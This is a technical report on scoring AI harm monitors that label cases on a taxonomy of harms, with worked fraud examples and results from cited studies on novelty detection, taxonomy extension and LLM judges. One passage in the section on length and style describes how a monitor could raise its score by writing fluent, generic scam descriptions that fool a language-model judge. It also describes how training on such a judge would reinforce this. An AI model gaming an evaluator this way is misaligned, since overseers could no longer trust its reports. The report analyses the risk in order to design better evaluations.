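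When the researchers corrected only the total on an invented medical tree with eight leaves, errors remained at individual branching points. The new method removed more of these errors as the sample grew. Its advantage was small on photographs of 30 species, where the largest error at any branching point fell from 0.125 to 0.034 with the new method and to 0.036 when the researchers corrected only the total. The method needs a fixed tree and a score chosen in advance, so it can't check probabilities for a category that nobody has added yet.

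### Why an accuracy target makes labels vaguer

DARTS lets a developer set an accuracy target, and the algorithm then chooses the penalty for an error. This is convenient, but for a monitor it seems better to set the penalty and let the accuracy follow. An accuracy target gives any true label full credit, so a stricter target pushes uncertain cases towards their hypernyms, however much detail the reader loses. In Goren and colleagues' results, raising the target from 90% to 99% cut coverage from 0.87 to 0.40, even with the better method.

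The price of an error also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a monitor is 98% sure of the exact leaf in familiar cases, and its belief in every other case matches the example. The table shows the overall accuracy for each way of labelling the uncertain cases, and the most specific choice that meets a 90% accuracy target.

| Share of uncertain cases | "Impersonation fraud" | "Fraud" | "Financial harm" | Label under a 90% target |
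|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Impersonation fraud |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Fraud |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.96 | Financial harm |

The evidence in each uncertain case is the same in every row. The label gets vaguer only because uncertain cases become more common, for example when a new scam spreads, which is when investigators most need a specific description. The first row has the opposite problem, because 30% of the labels on uncertain cases are false, but the many familiar cases keep overall accuracy at 95%.

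### Setting the price from costs

It is better to set $\lambda$ directly, as the damage done by a false label divided by the value of one bit. If a bit saves a reviewer 5 minutes and a false label wastes 20, much as in the earlier example with tree distance, $\lambda$ is 4 and the best label is again "Fraud". If the victim is about to send the money, faster sorting is worth more. If a bit is then worth 10 minutes, $\lambda$ falls to 2 and the best label is "Impersonation fraud". If the label automatically closes someone's account, a false one might do damage equivalent to 100 wasted minutes. At 5 minutes per bit, $\lambda$ is then 20 and the best label is "Harm", which in practice leaves the decision to a person.

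A more serious harm therefore doesn't always call for a higher $\lambda$. When a harm is more serious, an error can do more damage, but so can a vague label that leaves an urgent case in a general queue. A developer who raises $\lambda$ for every dangerous category may end up with the vaguest labels on the most urgent cases.

The penalty can also depend on the type of error. Suppose one team handles all fraud. A false label loses 8 bits if it sends a case to that team by mistake or misses the financial side of a case entirely, but only 1 bit if the case is some other kind of fraud. In the example, "Impersonation fraud" then scores 0.75, "Financial harm" 0.55 and "Fraud" 0.50. If every error lost 8 bits, "Financial harm" would score highest, so applying the worst-case penalty to every error makes labels vaguer than the actual penalties justify.

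Reviewers' preferences would be a poor substitute for these cost estimates, because people often like precise answers even when they are wrong. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in how people rank estimates. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts one of these studies, in which participants knew that the United Nations had 159 members but still preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300" in 90% of cases. People also give answers that are too precise. In the 1997 experiments, ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 43% of the time. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave more specific answers than their own standard of confidence allowed, although a "don't know" option gave them a way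 to avoid this. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), a paper in epistemology, argues that rational guessing involves the same trade-off. In its model, a false guess is worth zero and a true one is worth $J^Q$, where $Q$ is the share of possible answers the guess rules out and $J$ is how much the guesser values informativeness. If a student has a 38% chance of choosing Yale and a 30% chance of choosing Harvard, with two less likely schools left, "Yale" is the best guess when $J$ is above 10.25, and "Yale or Harvard" is best when $J$ is between 2.80 and 10.25.

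In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper objects that this formula makes the choice between two guesses depend on how finely someone divides the remaining possibilities. The reward in DARTS has the same weakness. If the owner of the example taxonomy splits each of the eight leaves outside financial harm in two, every label on the fraud path gains 0.58 bits. "Fraud" then overtakes "Impersonation fraud" at a price of 2.08 instead of 2.67, although the fraud branch has not changed. Skipper's alternative raises $J$ to the power of the label's information content, so the total number of answers cancels out when two guesses are compared. A developer who keeps the simpler reward should recalculate the price after each change to the taxonomy.

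Publishing the penalty for an error would also make monitors easier to compare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a test's instructions state the confidence required to answer, for example 50% with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer or 90% with a penalty of 9. The paper describes penalties that reflect real-world harm as ideal but impractical, because they depend on the application and its users. That objection is weaker for a monitor whose developer knows who receives each flag and what happens next.

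Applying the penalty for an error when the monitor produces a label is usually better than training it into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model only one balance between answering and declining, and describes earlier work that trained a separate model for each penalty. A monitor that stores its leaf probabilities can apply different penalties to the same case, giving an investigator the label "Impersonation fraud" and an automatic account-closure system the label "Harm".

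## What counts as the right label for a harm with no category

A child asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) uses this example to show a gap in current safety taxonomies. Egal and Taskin audited 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies, and found none that covered a child's passive disclosure, in which a child reveals possible harm by another person without asking for help.

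Only 144 of the categories had definitions clear enough to classify. Of these, 104 describe what a model outputs, 25 describe what a user intends and 15 describe the user's own situation. Ten of those 15 concern harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependence, and none concerns harm from another person. Most of the 30 unclassified categories had a name but no published definition, so one of them may have been meant to cover harm from another person.

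Several of the lists mention child abuse, but as prohibited content. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers responses that enable or encourage them, so it doesn't fit a child's message. OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts physical injury, so it could arguably include the message, but the flag would indicate violent content rather than a child in danger. The classifiers in the audit use flags to block, filter or refuse, and Egal and Taskin argue that suppressing a disclosure makes the problem worse.

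All the scores described so far compare a label with a true category. A novel harm has no category of its own, so a developer has to decide which label counts as correct before using these scores.

### Three standards of correctness

Under an existing-category standard, the right label is the deepest category in the current taxonomy that fits the case. This assumes that every harm belongs under some useful broader category even when no leaf fits, and that a monitor shouldn't be penalized for gaps in the taxonomy. A developer can apply this standard immediately, but the first assumption can fail. A flat list has nothing between its entries and the root, so the right label for the child's message could be "Harm", and a monitor would get a perfect score for that uninformative label. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, similarly objects that gaps are hard to find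 and new risks hard to accommodate without a hierarchy.

Under a new-leaf standard, reviewers study the case, add a category for it and score the monitor's original label against that category. The standard treats the taxonomy as an unfinished record of known harms. It assumes that reviewers can recognise a new kind of harm and agree on where it belongs in the taxonomy. It also assumes that a good monitor should be able to name the harm before the reviewers do.

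Under a description standard, reviewers write a reference description of the case, and a label is right to the extent that it matches that description. This assumes that a label should describe what happened, and that people can describe an event without deciding how to classify it. Egal and Taskin do something similar when they name the missing case "Passive Disclosure of External Harm" and define it in one sentence, without placing it in a taxonomy. The difficulty is comparing the two texts, since there are no shared ancestors to count as there are in a tree, but a judge can still grade the match.

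The existing-category and new-leaf standards can rank the same labels in opposite orders. Suppose a fraudster's program poses as a customer's AI assistant and persuades a shop's AI agent to pay a refund. This is impersonation fraud, but it is neither a cloned-voice call nor a fake-executive request. One monitor labels it "Impersonation fraud". Another labels it "Fake-assistant refund request", and the reviewers later add a leaf with that meaning. The table gives each label's hF on the example tree. The calculation counts the root and places the new name directly below "Impersonation fraud".

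| Label | Existing-category standard | New-leaf standard |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Fake-assistant refund request | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Fraud | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Harm | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The known parent and the correct new name swap scores when the standard changes. Under the existing-category standard, the new name also gets the same score as "Fake-executive payment request", because hF counts both as over-specialised. A monitor trained on this score would learn not to name new harms, and lowering β to make it more cautious would strengthen that effect.

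### Finding the closest existing category

Most of the experimental work on the existing-category standard comes from image recognition, where researchers call the task hierarchical novelty detection. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, wanted a classifier to answer "new cat" or "new dog" instead of "unknown". The right answer is the closest known category above the unseen class in the hierarchy.

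A classifier has no examples of unseen classes to learn from, so Lee and colleagues created substitutes by temporarily removing a category from the taxonomy during training and treating its images as new members of the parent category. With "Persian cat" removed, for example, a photograph of a Persian cat became an example of "new cat". The same method could work for a monitor, since a developer can remove known types of fraud.

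The test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used 1,000 known classes and about 16,000 novel ones. A classifier that answers "new" more often does better on novel classes and worse on known ones, so the researchers compared the methods with each set to get half of the known images right. The best method found the correct parent for 19% of the novel images, compared with 11% for a version of DARTS adapted to the task. On a smaller set of animal photographs with only ten novel classes, the two methods scored 54% and 37%.

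Lee and colleagues treat all novel classes under the same parent as one class. ImageNet had 396 parent categories, so on average about 40 novel classes shared each correct label. A monitor scored this way would score no higher for distinguishing a fake-assistant refund request from another new kind of impersonation fraud.

In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) built their test by removing categories at various depths and relabelling the affected images with the nearest remaining ancestor. Their classifier adds a "none of the known children" option below each broad category, like the stopping child that Plaud and colleagues suggested, and picks the label with the lowest expected tree distance. The table shows how often this classifier and one that always names a leaf gave exactly the right label, with every class weighted equally.

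| Photographs | Known classes, always a leaf | Known classes, ProHOC | Novel classes, always a leaf | Novel classes, ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Species | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 0% | 22.7% |

On the species photographs, ProHOC gained 35.6 points of exact accuracy on novel classes and lost 14.7 on known ones, so it would get more cases exactly right only if more than about 29% of cases were novel. A monitor probably sees a much smaller share. However, exact accuracy understates ProHOC's benefit, because its labels for known species were slightly closer to the truth on average, at 0.78 steps away compared with 0.85.

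When scoring, Wallin and colleagues convert "new kind of cat" to "cat". Doing the same on the example tree would raise "Fake-assistant refund request" from 0.89 to 1.00 under the existing-category standard and remove the penalty for a new name. But any other invented name under "Impersonation fraud" would also get 1.00, even if it described a different scam.

The conversion also hides the difference between uncertainty and novelty. "Impersonation fraud" can mean that the monitor couldn't identify which known kind it was, or that it found a kind that isn't on the list. An investigator would look for more evidence in the first case and start a new file in the second. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the international classification of diseases, lists "Other" and "Unspecified" as separate residual categories. A harm taxonomy could do the same, with "other impersonation fraud" for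 a new kind and "unspecified impersonation fraud" for missing detail.

The two situations are hard to tell apart in practice. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) examined ProHOC's predictions on photographs of species. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when ProHOC predicted a leaf category, but not when it predicted a broader one. About 41% of the broader labels were false, and another 40% were exactly one step above the correct label. Adding up the probabilities of everything below a category made confidence informative again, but only about whether the case belonged somewhere in that branch, not whether it was new.

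Training on unlabelled images also made the model overconfident about novel classes. It assigned them to deeper and deeper categories, and the researchers had to block assignments that appeared unusually late in training. A monitor that learns from its own unreviewed labels might similarly put a new scam in an old category.

These experiments assume that categories close together in the tree also look alike. Wallin and colleagues rearranged part of the ImageNet hierarchy because it put laptops and computer keyboards nine steps apart. Harm taxonomies often follow laws or company policies, so neighbouring categories may have little text in common. A monitor could then miss the official parent category even if it interpreted the case correctly.

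### Adding a category and scoring the label later

Harm taxonomies sometimes gain categories after review. In *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), annotators who found no suitable category chose "Other" and either picked from a list of extra hazards or described the hazard in their own words. The researchers later turned the free-text answers into nine further categories, including malware, manipulation and "Fraud/Deception". A monitor that wrote "Fraud" before this revision would have been wrong under the existing-category standard, because the right answer was "Other".

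Not all the new categories were specific, since one was "Immoral/Unethical". If reviewers define a new leaf vaguely, a monitor that describes the harm more precisely will lose points for over-specialisation.

Language models can also propose categories. *ReLTEx* (2026) prompts a model for new subcategories that are as specific as the existing ones, excluding synonyms and broader concepts. A judge then checks that each proposal is a type of the parent category. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that records where each added category came from. Such a record would be useful when scoring monitors, because reviewers who see a monitor's label may adopt it as the name of the new category. The monitor would then get a perfect score for matching its own words. To avoid this, reviewers should define the category before they see the label.

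*SemEval-2016 Task 14* (Jurgens and Pilehvar, 2016) is a larger test of taxonomy extension, in which programs placed new words in WordNet. The programs received 600 test words with definitions and had to either attach each word below an existing concept or merge it with one as a synonym. The organisers scored each placement by Wu-Palmer similarity, which equals hF for a single label on a tree, and counted a wrong choice between attaching and merging as one extra step.

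A simple baseline took the first noun or verb in the definition and attached the new word to that word's most common sense. It scored 0.514, compared with 0.523 for the best of the 13 systems and 0.227 for a random position. The baseline was often too general. It placed "hot reactor", a person whose blood pressure rises abnormally under stress, directly under "person", although "sick person" would have been more specific. Similarity to the right position is therefore weak evidence that a system has understood what is new. The systems predate modern language models. The task supplied both the word and the definition, so it didn't test whether they could name a new concept.

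*Studying Taxonomy Enrichment on Diachronic WordNet Versions* (2020) takes words that appear only in a later release of WordNet and scores attempts to place them in an earlier one, using the later release as the reference. It accepts a word's grandparents as well as its parents, to make the evaluation less strict. By that rule, "Fraud" would count as fully correct for the fake-assistant case.

Biologists have more experience with delayed scoring. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring contest, research groups predict the functions of proteins and then wait for laboratory results. For the second contest, groups submitted predictions by January 2014, and the organisers scored them against the laboratory results available that September. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* notes that the set of test proteins and the contest results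 depend on the scoring date.

Scoring too early penalizes correct predictions that nobody has confirmed yet. *Phylogenetic Profiling* notes that a missing annotation isn't evidence of a missing function, so counting every unlisted prediction as false biases the results. For harm labels, this bias would favour the known parent label. Suppose monitor A labels ten new impersonation frauds "Impersonation fraud" and monitor B gives each a correct new name. If reviewers have added leaves for three of the ten, A averages 0.97 and B 0.92. Once they have added eight, A averages 0.91 and B 0.98.

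A developer could leave cases out of the average until reviewers have decided on their labels. This removes the bias against new names, but reviewers may settle the easiest or most publicised cases first.

A longer wait doesn't necessarily change the ranking. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth contest, which compared 148 methods over a five-year wait. Rankings were stable over the years in the traditional tests, but less so for proteins that already had some known functions and gained more. Rankings based on harm labels could also be less stable if a case first filed as fraud later gets a second category for voice cloning.

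*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that repeats the scoring with each data release, about every eight weeks. The server keeps the prediction programs offline so that they can't see later data, and it counts the ancestors of each category, which reduces the damage when a category becomes obsolete. A monitor's developer could likewise store the original labels, score them immediately under the existing-category standard, and score them again after each taxonomy revision. Labeling a protein mostly requires waiting for evidence about categories that already exist, while labeling a novel harm also requires someone to create the category.

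Delayed scoring changes which label a monitor should give. By the majority rule for tree distance, the monitor should give a new name only if that name is more likely than not to match the leaf that reviewers eventually add. The monitor therefore has to predict the reviewers' decision as well as understand the harm.

### When reviewers disagree about the category

Reviewers may not agree on where a new harm belongs. In Jurgens and Pilehvar's task, the two organisers independently placed all 1,000 words and agreed on only 37.5%. Most disagreements were small, with an average similarity of 0.74 between the two positions, and often one person had simply found a more specific concept. The organisers settled the disagreements by discussion and replaced the few words that neither could place, so the hardest cases aren't in the results. Harms may be no easier to place. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators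 agreed about 74% of the time, even though most of the categories were already defined.

Sometimes the right parent is missing too. WordNet had no concept of a computer account, so it had no suitable parent for "root", the administrator's account on some operating systems. In other cases the decision depends on how someone reads a category name. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, added a subcategory for the welfare and rights of AI systems under "AI system capability & safety", on the grounds that "safety" could include the safety of AI from humans.

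Reviewers could disagree in the same way about the fake-assistant case. One might put it below "Impersonation fraud", while another might put it directly below "Fraud" because the program deceived another program, not a person. The table shows the hF of three labels under each decision.

| Label | New leaf below "Impersonation fraud" | New leaf directly below "Fraud" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
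| Fake-assistant refund request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fraud | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When reviewers disagree about where to put the new leaf, "Impersonation fraud" has almost no advantage over "Fraud". The disagreement doesn't affect the score for a new name, because the name matches the leaf wherever the reviewers put it. This requires matching the name by its meaning, not by a parent that the monitor has chosen. Averaging over the reviewers' placements seems better than forcing a consensus, since it preserves the uncertainty about the leaf's position.

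### New names for old harms

A monitor that writes its own labels may rename a harm that already has a category. For example, "grandchild-in-distress phone scam" could be another name for a cloned-voice emergency call. The label scores 1.00 if the scoring program treats it as a synonym, but 0.80, the same as a false sibling, if the program treats it as a new leaf under "Impersonation fraud".

The program should therefore look for a matching existing category before it accepts a new one. Otherwise, a reward for new names would encourage the monitor to rename familiar harms, and investigators would see one growing problem as several small ones. The WordNet task gives little evidence about how well this check works. Only 32 of its 600 test words were synonyms of existing concepts, so a program that treated every word as a new concept would have been right about whether it was new 95% of the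 time.

Matching can also be too loose, because whether two names mean the same harm depends partly on what the taxonomy is for. For example, treating scam calls made by an actor as the same harm as scam calls made with a cloned voice would hide a difference that matters to a team trying to restrict voice-cloning tools.

### Whether one incident is enough

The first case of a new harm doesn't show which of its details define the new category. The fake-assistant case has at least four features: the program posed as an assistant, it deceived an AI agent, it obtained a refund, and the victim was a shop. Any combination of these could define the category, which gives $2^4-1=15$ possibilities. If a second fake assistant then persuades an airline's agent to transfer loyalty points, the two cases share only the first two features. Either or both of these could define the category, so three possibilities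 remain.

The monitor's original name may then be too narrow. If the reviewers call the new leaf "Fake-assistant fraud", the monitor's "Fake-assistant refund request" becomes a subtype of it and scores 0.91 instead of 1.00, a small loss for a label that correctly described the only known case.

Image tests avoid the problem by using classes with many examples. Lee and colleagues dropped ImageNet's novel classes with fewer than 50 images to make their measurements reliable. Waiting for 50 cases of a serious harm would defeat the purpose of a monitor, and waiting for even a second case could be dangerous.

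One incident is enough for a reference description, however, because the reviewers only have to record what happened. They could score the monitor's label against that description first, and add a provisional leaf if they think the harm may recur. They could then use a later case to decide whether to keep the leaf, broaden it or merge it with another. Until then, a low score against the provisional leaf is weak evidence that the monitor was wrong.

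## Scoring free text: placing it on a taxonomy, judging it, or testing it on a reader

A monitor that writes its own labels may call the cloned-voice case a "grandchild-in-distress phone scam". Formulas such as hF and information content don't apply to this text until someone connects it to a category or gives it a number. A program can place the text on the taxonomy. A language model acting as a judge can grade how well the text matches a reference description, or a reader who sees only the label can try to pick the case out from similar ones. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from photographs and from reviews of research papers, so it applies only indirectly to harm labels. The scores for the tree of harms are again worked examples.

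### Text similarity is a weak substitute

The approach that takes the least work is to ignore the taxonomy and measure how similar the label is to the name of the true category. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested whether such measures track hP and hR. They sampled 100,000 pairs of categories from two taxonomies, one of 10,000 species and one of general concepts from Wikidata, a public database. One category in each pair was a leaf and the other was up to seven steps away. For hR, they compared leaves only with their own ancestors, so every label was true and only its specificity varied.

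The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is 1 if two measures order everything the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they give opposite orders.

| Measure | Species, hP | Species, hR | General, hP | General, hR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shared words (ROUGE) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of meaning (SentenceBERT) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
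| Entailment | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| CLIP, name with name | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, image with name | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Shared words probably help because the name of a species often contains the name of its group, as "gray seal" contains "seal". Shared words are less useful for harms. "Cloned-voice emergency call" shares no words with "Impersonation fraud" or "Fraud", but shares two with "hoax emergency call", a different harm.

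CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, did best when it compared the label with a photograph of the true category rather than with the category's name. The equivalent for a monitor would be to compare the label with the case record. But a correlation of 0.35 with hP is still too low for a score that must separate true labels from false ones.

### Placing a label on the taxonomy

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore wrote a program that first assigns each answer to a category, so that they could calculate hP and hR in the usual way. It works as follows:

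1. Convert the answer and all category names to lower case and remove the punctuation.
2. Use CLIP to measure how similar the answer is to every category name.
3. Look for category names that appear word for word in the answer, first among the ten most similar and then in the rest of the taxonomy. If there are several, take the deepest.
4. If there are none, look for names that share a run of four words with the answer, then three, then two.
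5. If there is still no match and the ten best similarity scores are nearly tied, take the deepest category that is an ancestor of at least four of them.
6. Otherwise, take the most similar category.

To test the program, the researchers placed 416 model answers on the species taxonomy by hand. The best version chose the same category 47% of the time, versus 30% for CLIP similarity alone and 18% for exact matching. Its average hF against the hand-placed categories was 0.80. On the tree of harms, confusing a cloned-voice call with a fake-executive request also scores 0.80, so the program's average placement error can be as large as the monitor errors the score is meant to measure.

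The errors also affect vague and specific answers differently, as these examples from the paper show.

| True species | Model's answer | Category assigned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutton's vireo | bird | Perching birds | Adds a true detail |
| Velvety tree ant | ant | Carpenter ants, typical sugar ants and allies | Adds a false detail |
| Nuttall's snapdragon | species | Animals | Makes an empty answer false |
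| Strawberry poison-dart frog | Strawberry poison frog | Animals | Removes nearly all the correct detail |

The program always returns a category and prefers deep ones, so it can place an answer such as "bird" in a more specific category than the model gave. The same error could raise or lower a monitor's score when it writes "scam". A developer could reduce the problem by letting the program return the root or no category, and by placing a sample of each monitor's vague and specific labels by hand to see which ones the program places differently. A current language model would probably place labels more accurately than CLIP and word matching do, but it would need the same check.

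### Rankings that depend on the placement

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used their program to compare eight models that describe images. On the species photographs, LLaVA, an open model, came last by exact match, with 0.4% of its answers correct, but third by hF. InternLM-XComposer2 came fourth by exact match and last by hF. GPT-4 came first by a wide margin by exact match, with 14% correct, and second by hF. To explain LLaVA's result, the researchers point to its high hP and low hR, which mean that it left the true path less often than other models but gave little detail.

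That explanation is doubtful. The researchers note that hP can't be lower than hR when the true category is a leaf, as it always is in their tests. This is correct if all the leaves are equally deep. Yet their species results list an hP of 0.30 to 0.36 and an hR of 0.62 to 0.69 for the eight models. The two columns may be swapped, or the program may have calculated something else. If they are swapped, LLaVA was among the least accurate and most specific models, the opposite of the published interpretation. Swapping them wouldn't change hF, so the change in ranking stands. But the eight hF values lie between 0.41 and 0.46, a narrow range given how often the program misplaces answers.

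*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) shows how much the placement rule can matter. The table gives the accuracy of two models on the same photographs.

| Form of answer | Scoring rule | LLaVA-OV | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | Answers not on the list are wrong | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Choice from a list | Answers not on the list go to the most similar class | 52.7% | 64.3% |
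| Free text | Every answer goes to the most similar class | 62.0% | 59.2% |

InternVL3.5 leads by 21 points under the first rule, but LLaVA-OV leads by 3 under the last. The second rule alone raised LLaVA-OV's score by 9 points on the same task, because the model often gave names that weren't on the list.

The wording of the question also affects specificity. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues told models to be as specific as possible about species, GPT-4 improved on both hP and hR, while the other models that responded to the instruction improved on one and got worse on the other. In a small demonstration, they had ChatGPT rewrite a bird classifier's prompt 30 times to make the classifier cautious and avoid false information, using either accuracy or hP and hR as feedback. Their instructions warned that always answering "Bird" would give a perfect hP and an hR of 0.5. That is an hF of 0.67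 for an answer that gives no information in a test containing only birds.

### Testing what follows from what

Entailment tests don't need a taxonomy. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The case is a cloned-voice emergency call" entails "The case is a fraud", but the reverse doesn't hold. A language model can test both directions and sort labels into four groups by which entailments hold.

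| Reference entails label | Label entails reference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| Yes | No | True but broader |
| No | Yes | More specific than the reference |
| No | No | False, or about something else |

In principle, entailment can separate missing detail from false detail, which text similarity can't do. But it correlated negatively with the hierarchical scores in two of the four comparisons by Snæbjarnarson and colleagues. It worked for closely related categories but poorly for distant ones. They used a small model and bare category names, many of them rare species, so a current language model that reads full descriptions of harms may do better.

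A more basic limitation is that the test doesn't measure how broad a label is, so "Impersonation fraud" and "Harm" both count as true but broader. A developer could measure breadth by collecting reference descriptions of many cases and counting how many entail the label. With one description for each of the 16 leaves, four entail "Fraud", so it gets 2 bits, the same as its information content on the tree.

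This count is sensitive to false positives. If the test wrongly answers yes for 5% of unrelated descriptions, a label that fits one case in 1,000 appears to fit about 51 in 1,000. Its measured specificity then drops from 10 bits to 4.3. Collecting more descriptions doesn't help, because the error rate limits how much specificity the test can measure. The developer would need a very accurate test or a small set of well-chosen neighbours.

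### What judges accept

A judge can combine truth and specificity in one grade. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) use six ordered grades because they had no taxonomy covering every possible answer. Many judges give only a yes or a no, and those can be very generous to vague answers.

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models to name the object in photographs from 10 collections, without a list of options. They scored the answers in four ways:

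- Text inclusion is 1 if the answer contains the exact name of the true class, and 0 otherwise.
- Llama inclusion is the yes-or-no verdict of a judge, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.
- Semantic similarity compares the meaning of the whole answer with that of the true name.
- Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and keeps the similarity of the best part.

The results for cars and aircraft, where the true classes are particular models, show how far these scores can diverge.

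| Model | Text inclusion | Judge's verdict | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| SigLIP, choosing from the list of classes | 69.2 | 69.2 | 89.1 |

LLaVA-OV never gave the exact name and had the lowest concept similarity of the 13 models, but the judge gave it the highest score. It beat SigLIP, which had the list of possible answers. This is most likely because the judge accepted answers such as "car". Its instructions were to accept an answer that describes the target, and they included no rule for answers that are too broad.

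The judge was also inconsistent about broad answers. It accepted "food" for a Caesar salad but mostly rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone, although both are true. Concept similarity can rank a false answer above a true one, as it did when it placed "creamy sauce" above "food" for a caprese salad.

Conti and colleagues combine the two scores to sort answers into four groups. An answer counts as correct if the judge accepts it, and as specific if its concept similarity is above 0.6, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Two scores are still better than one, because they separate a model that gives vague answers from one that confuses similar classes. For harm labels, however, similarity to the true name would be a poor measure of specificity, because "Impersonation fraud" and "Cloned-voice emergency call" look unrelated as text.

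Sorting answers into the four groups also showed that telling the models to be specific produced more wrong answers in every model. Naming the subject worked better. When the question asked for a type of flower or aircraft instead of a type of object, an average of 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. Similarly, a monitor might write better labels if an earlier step established that the case was fraud and the prompt then asked how the fraud worked instead of what the harm was.

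### Length, style and plausible filler

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to content. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, tested GPT-4o as a judge of peer reviews. They altered one human review for each of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and measured how much the average score changed, in standard deviations.

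| Change to the review | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Deleting every other sentence | −1.29 |
| Deleting every other sentence and having GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 |
| Replacing the review with one written from the paper's abstract alone | +0.72 |
| Having GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 |
| Adding meaningless fixed sentences | +0.11 |

The padding raised scores by a small but significant amount. Filling the gaps with plausible generated sentences had a larger effect. It removed about two thirds of the penalty for deletion, although the information was still missing. Reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract scored higher than the human reviews they replaced.

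A monitor could benefit from the same weakness by writing a fluent description of a typical scam without using the evidence in the case. "A criminal exploited the victim's trust and created a sense of urgency to obtain money" sounds informative but fits most frauds. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

The judge was still useful on unaltered text. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with an instructor's grades, the highest of any method tested. A judge may therefore be adequate for comparing finished monitors but risky as a reward, because training would reinforce any changes that raise its score.

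### Asking a reader to find the case

In the reader test, a person or a language model sees the label and a lineup of cases and has to pick the case the label describes, rather than judge whether the label is good. In similar tests of image captions, a listener uses a caption to find the right photograph among others like it. Interpretability research also uses such tests, in which a language model reads an explanation of a neuron in a neural network and predicts which texts activate it.

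Suppose the lineup has $N$ equally likely cases and a true label fits $m$ of them. A perfect reader picks the right one with probability $1/m$, compared with $1/N$ for a random guess. The gain in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{1/m}{1/N}=-\log_2\frac{m}{N}$$

When there is one case for each leaf of the tree, this equals the label's information content, so the reader test measures the same quantity without needing a taxonomy.

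The score for a false label depends on how much the reader trusts the label. A reader who trusts it completely gives the true case zero probability, so the score is minus infinity. A more realistic reader thinks the label is right with probability $t$ and otherwise treats all the cases as equally likely. The score is then $\log_2(tN/m+1-t)$ if the label is true and $\log_2(1-t)$ if it is false. The table shows the average scores for the example belief, with 16 cases in the lineup.

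| Label | Score if true, t = 0.9 | Average score, t = 0.9 | Average score, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial harm | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Fraud | 1.89 | **1.11** | 1.13 |
| Impersonation fraud | 2.87 | 1.01 | **1.27** |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 3.86 | −0.45 | 0.37 |

A trusting reader loses 3.3 bits from a false label and a sceptical one loses 1.7, so the penalty for an error grows with the reader's trust. The best label is "Fraud" for the trusting reader and "Impersonation fraud" for the sceptical one, who loses less if the label is false. A developer could set $t$ to match how investigators actually treat labels.

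The choice of neighbours matters just as much. The table gives a reader's chance of success for each of two lineups of four cases. The reader picks the closest match if no case fits exactly.

| Label | Cloned-voice call and three non-financial harms | Cloned-voice call and the three other frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Impersonation fraud | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 1.00 | 1.00 |
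| Fake-executive payment request | 1.00 | 0 |

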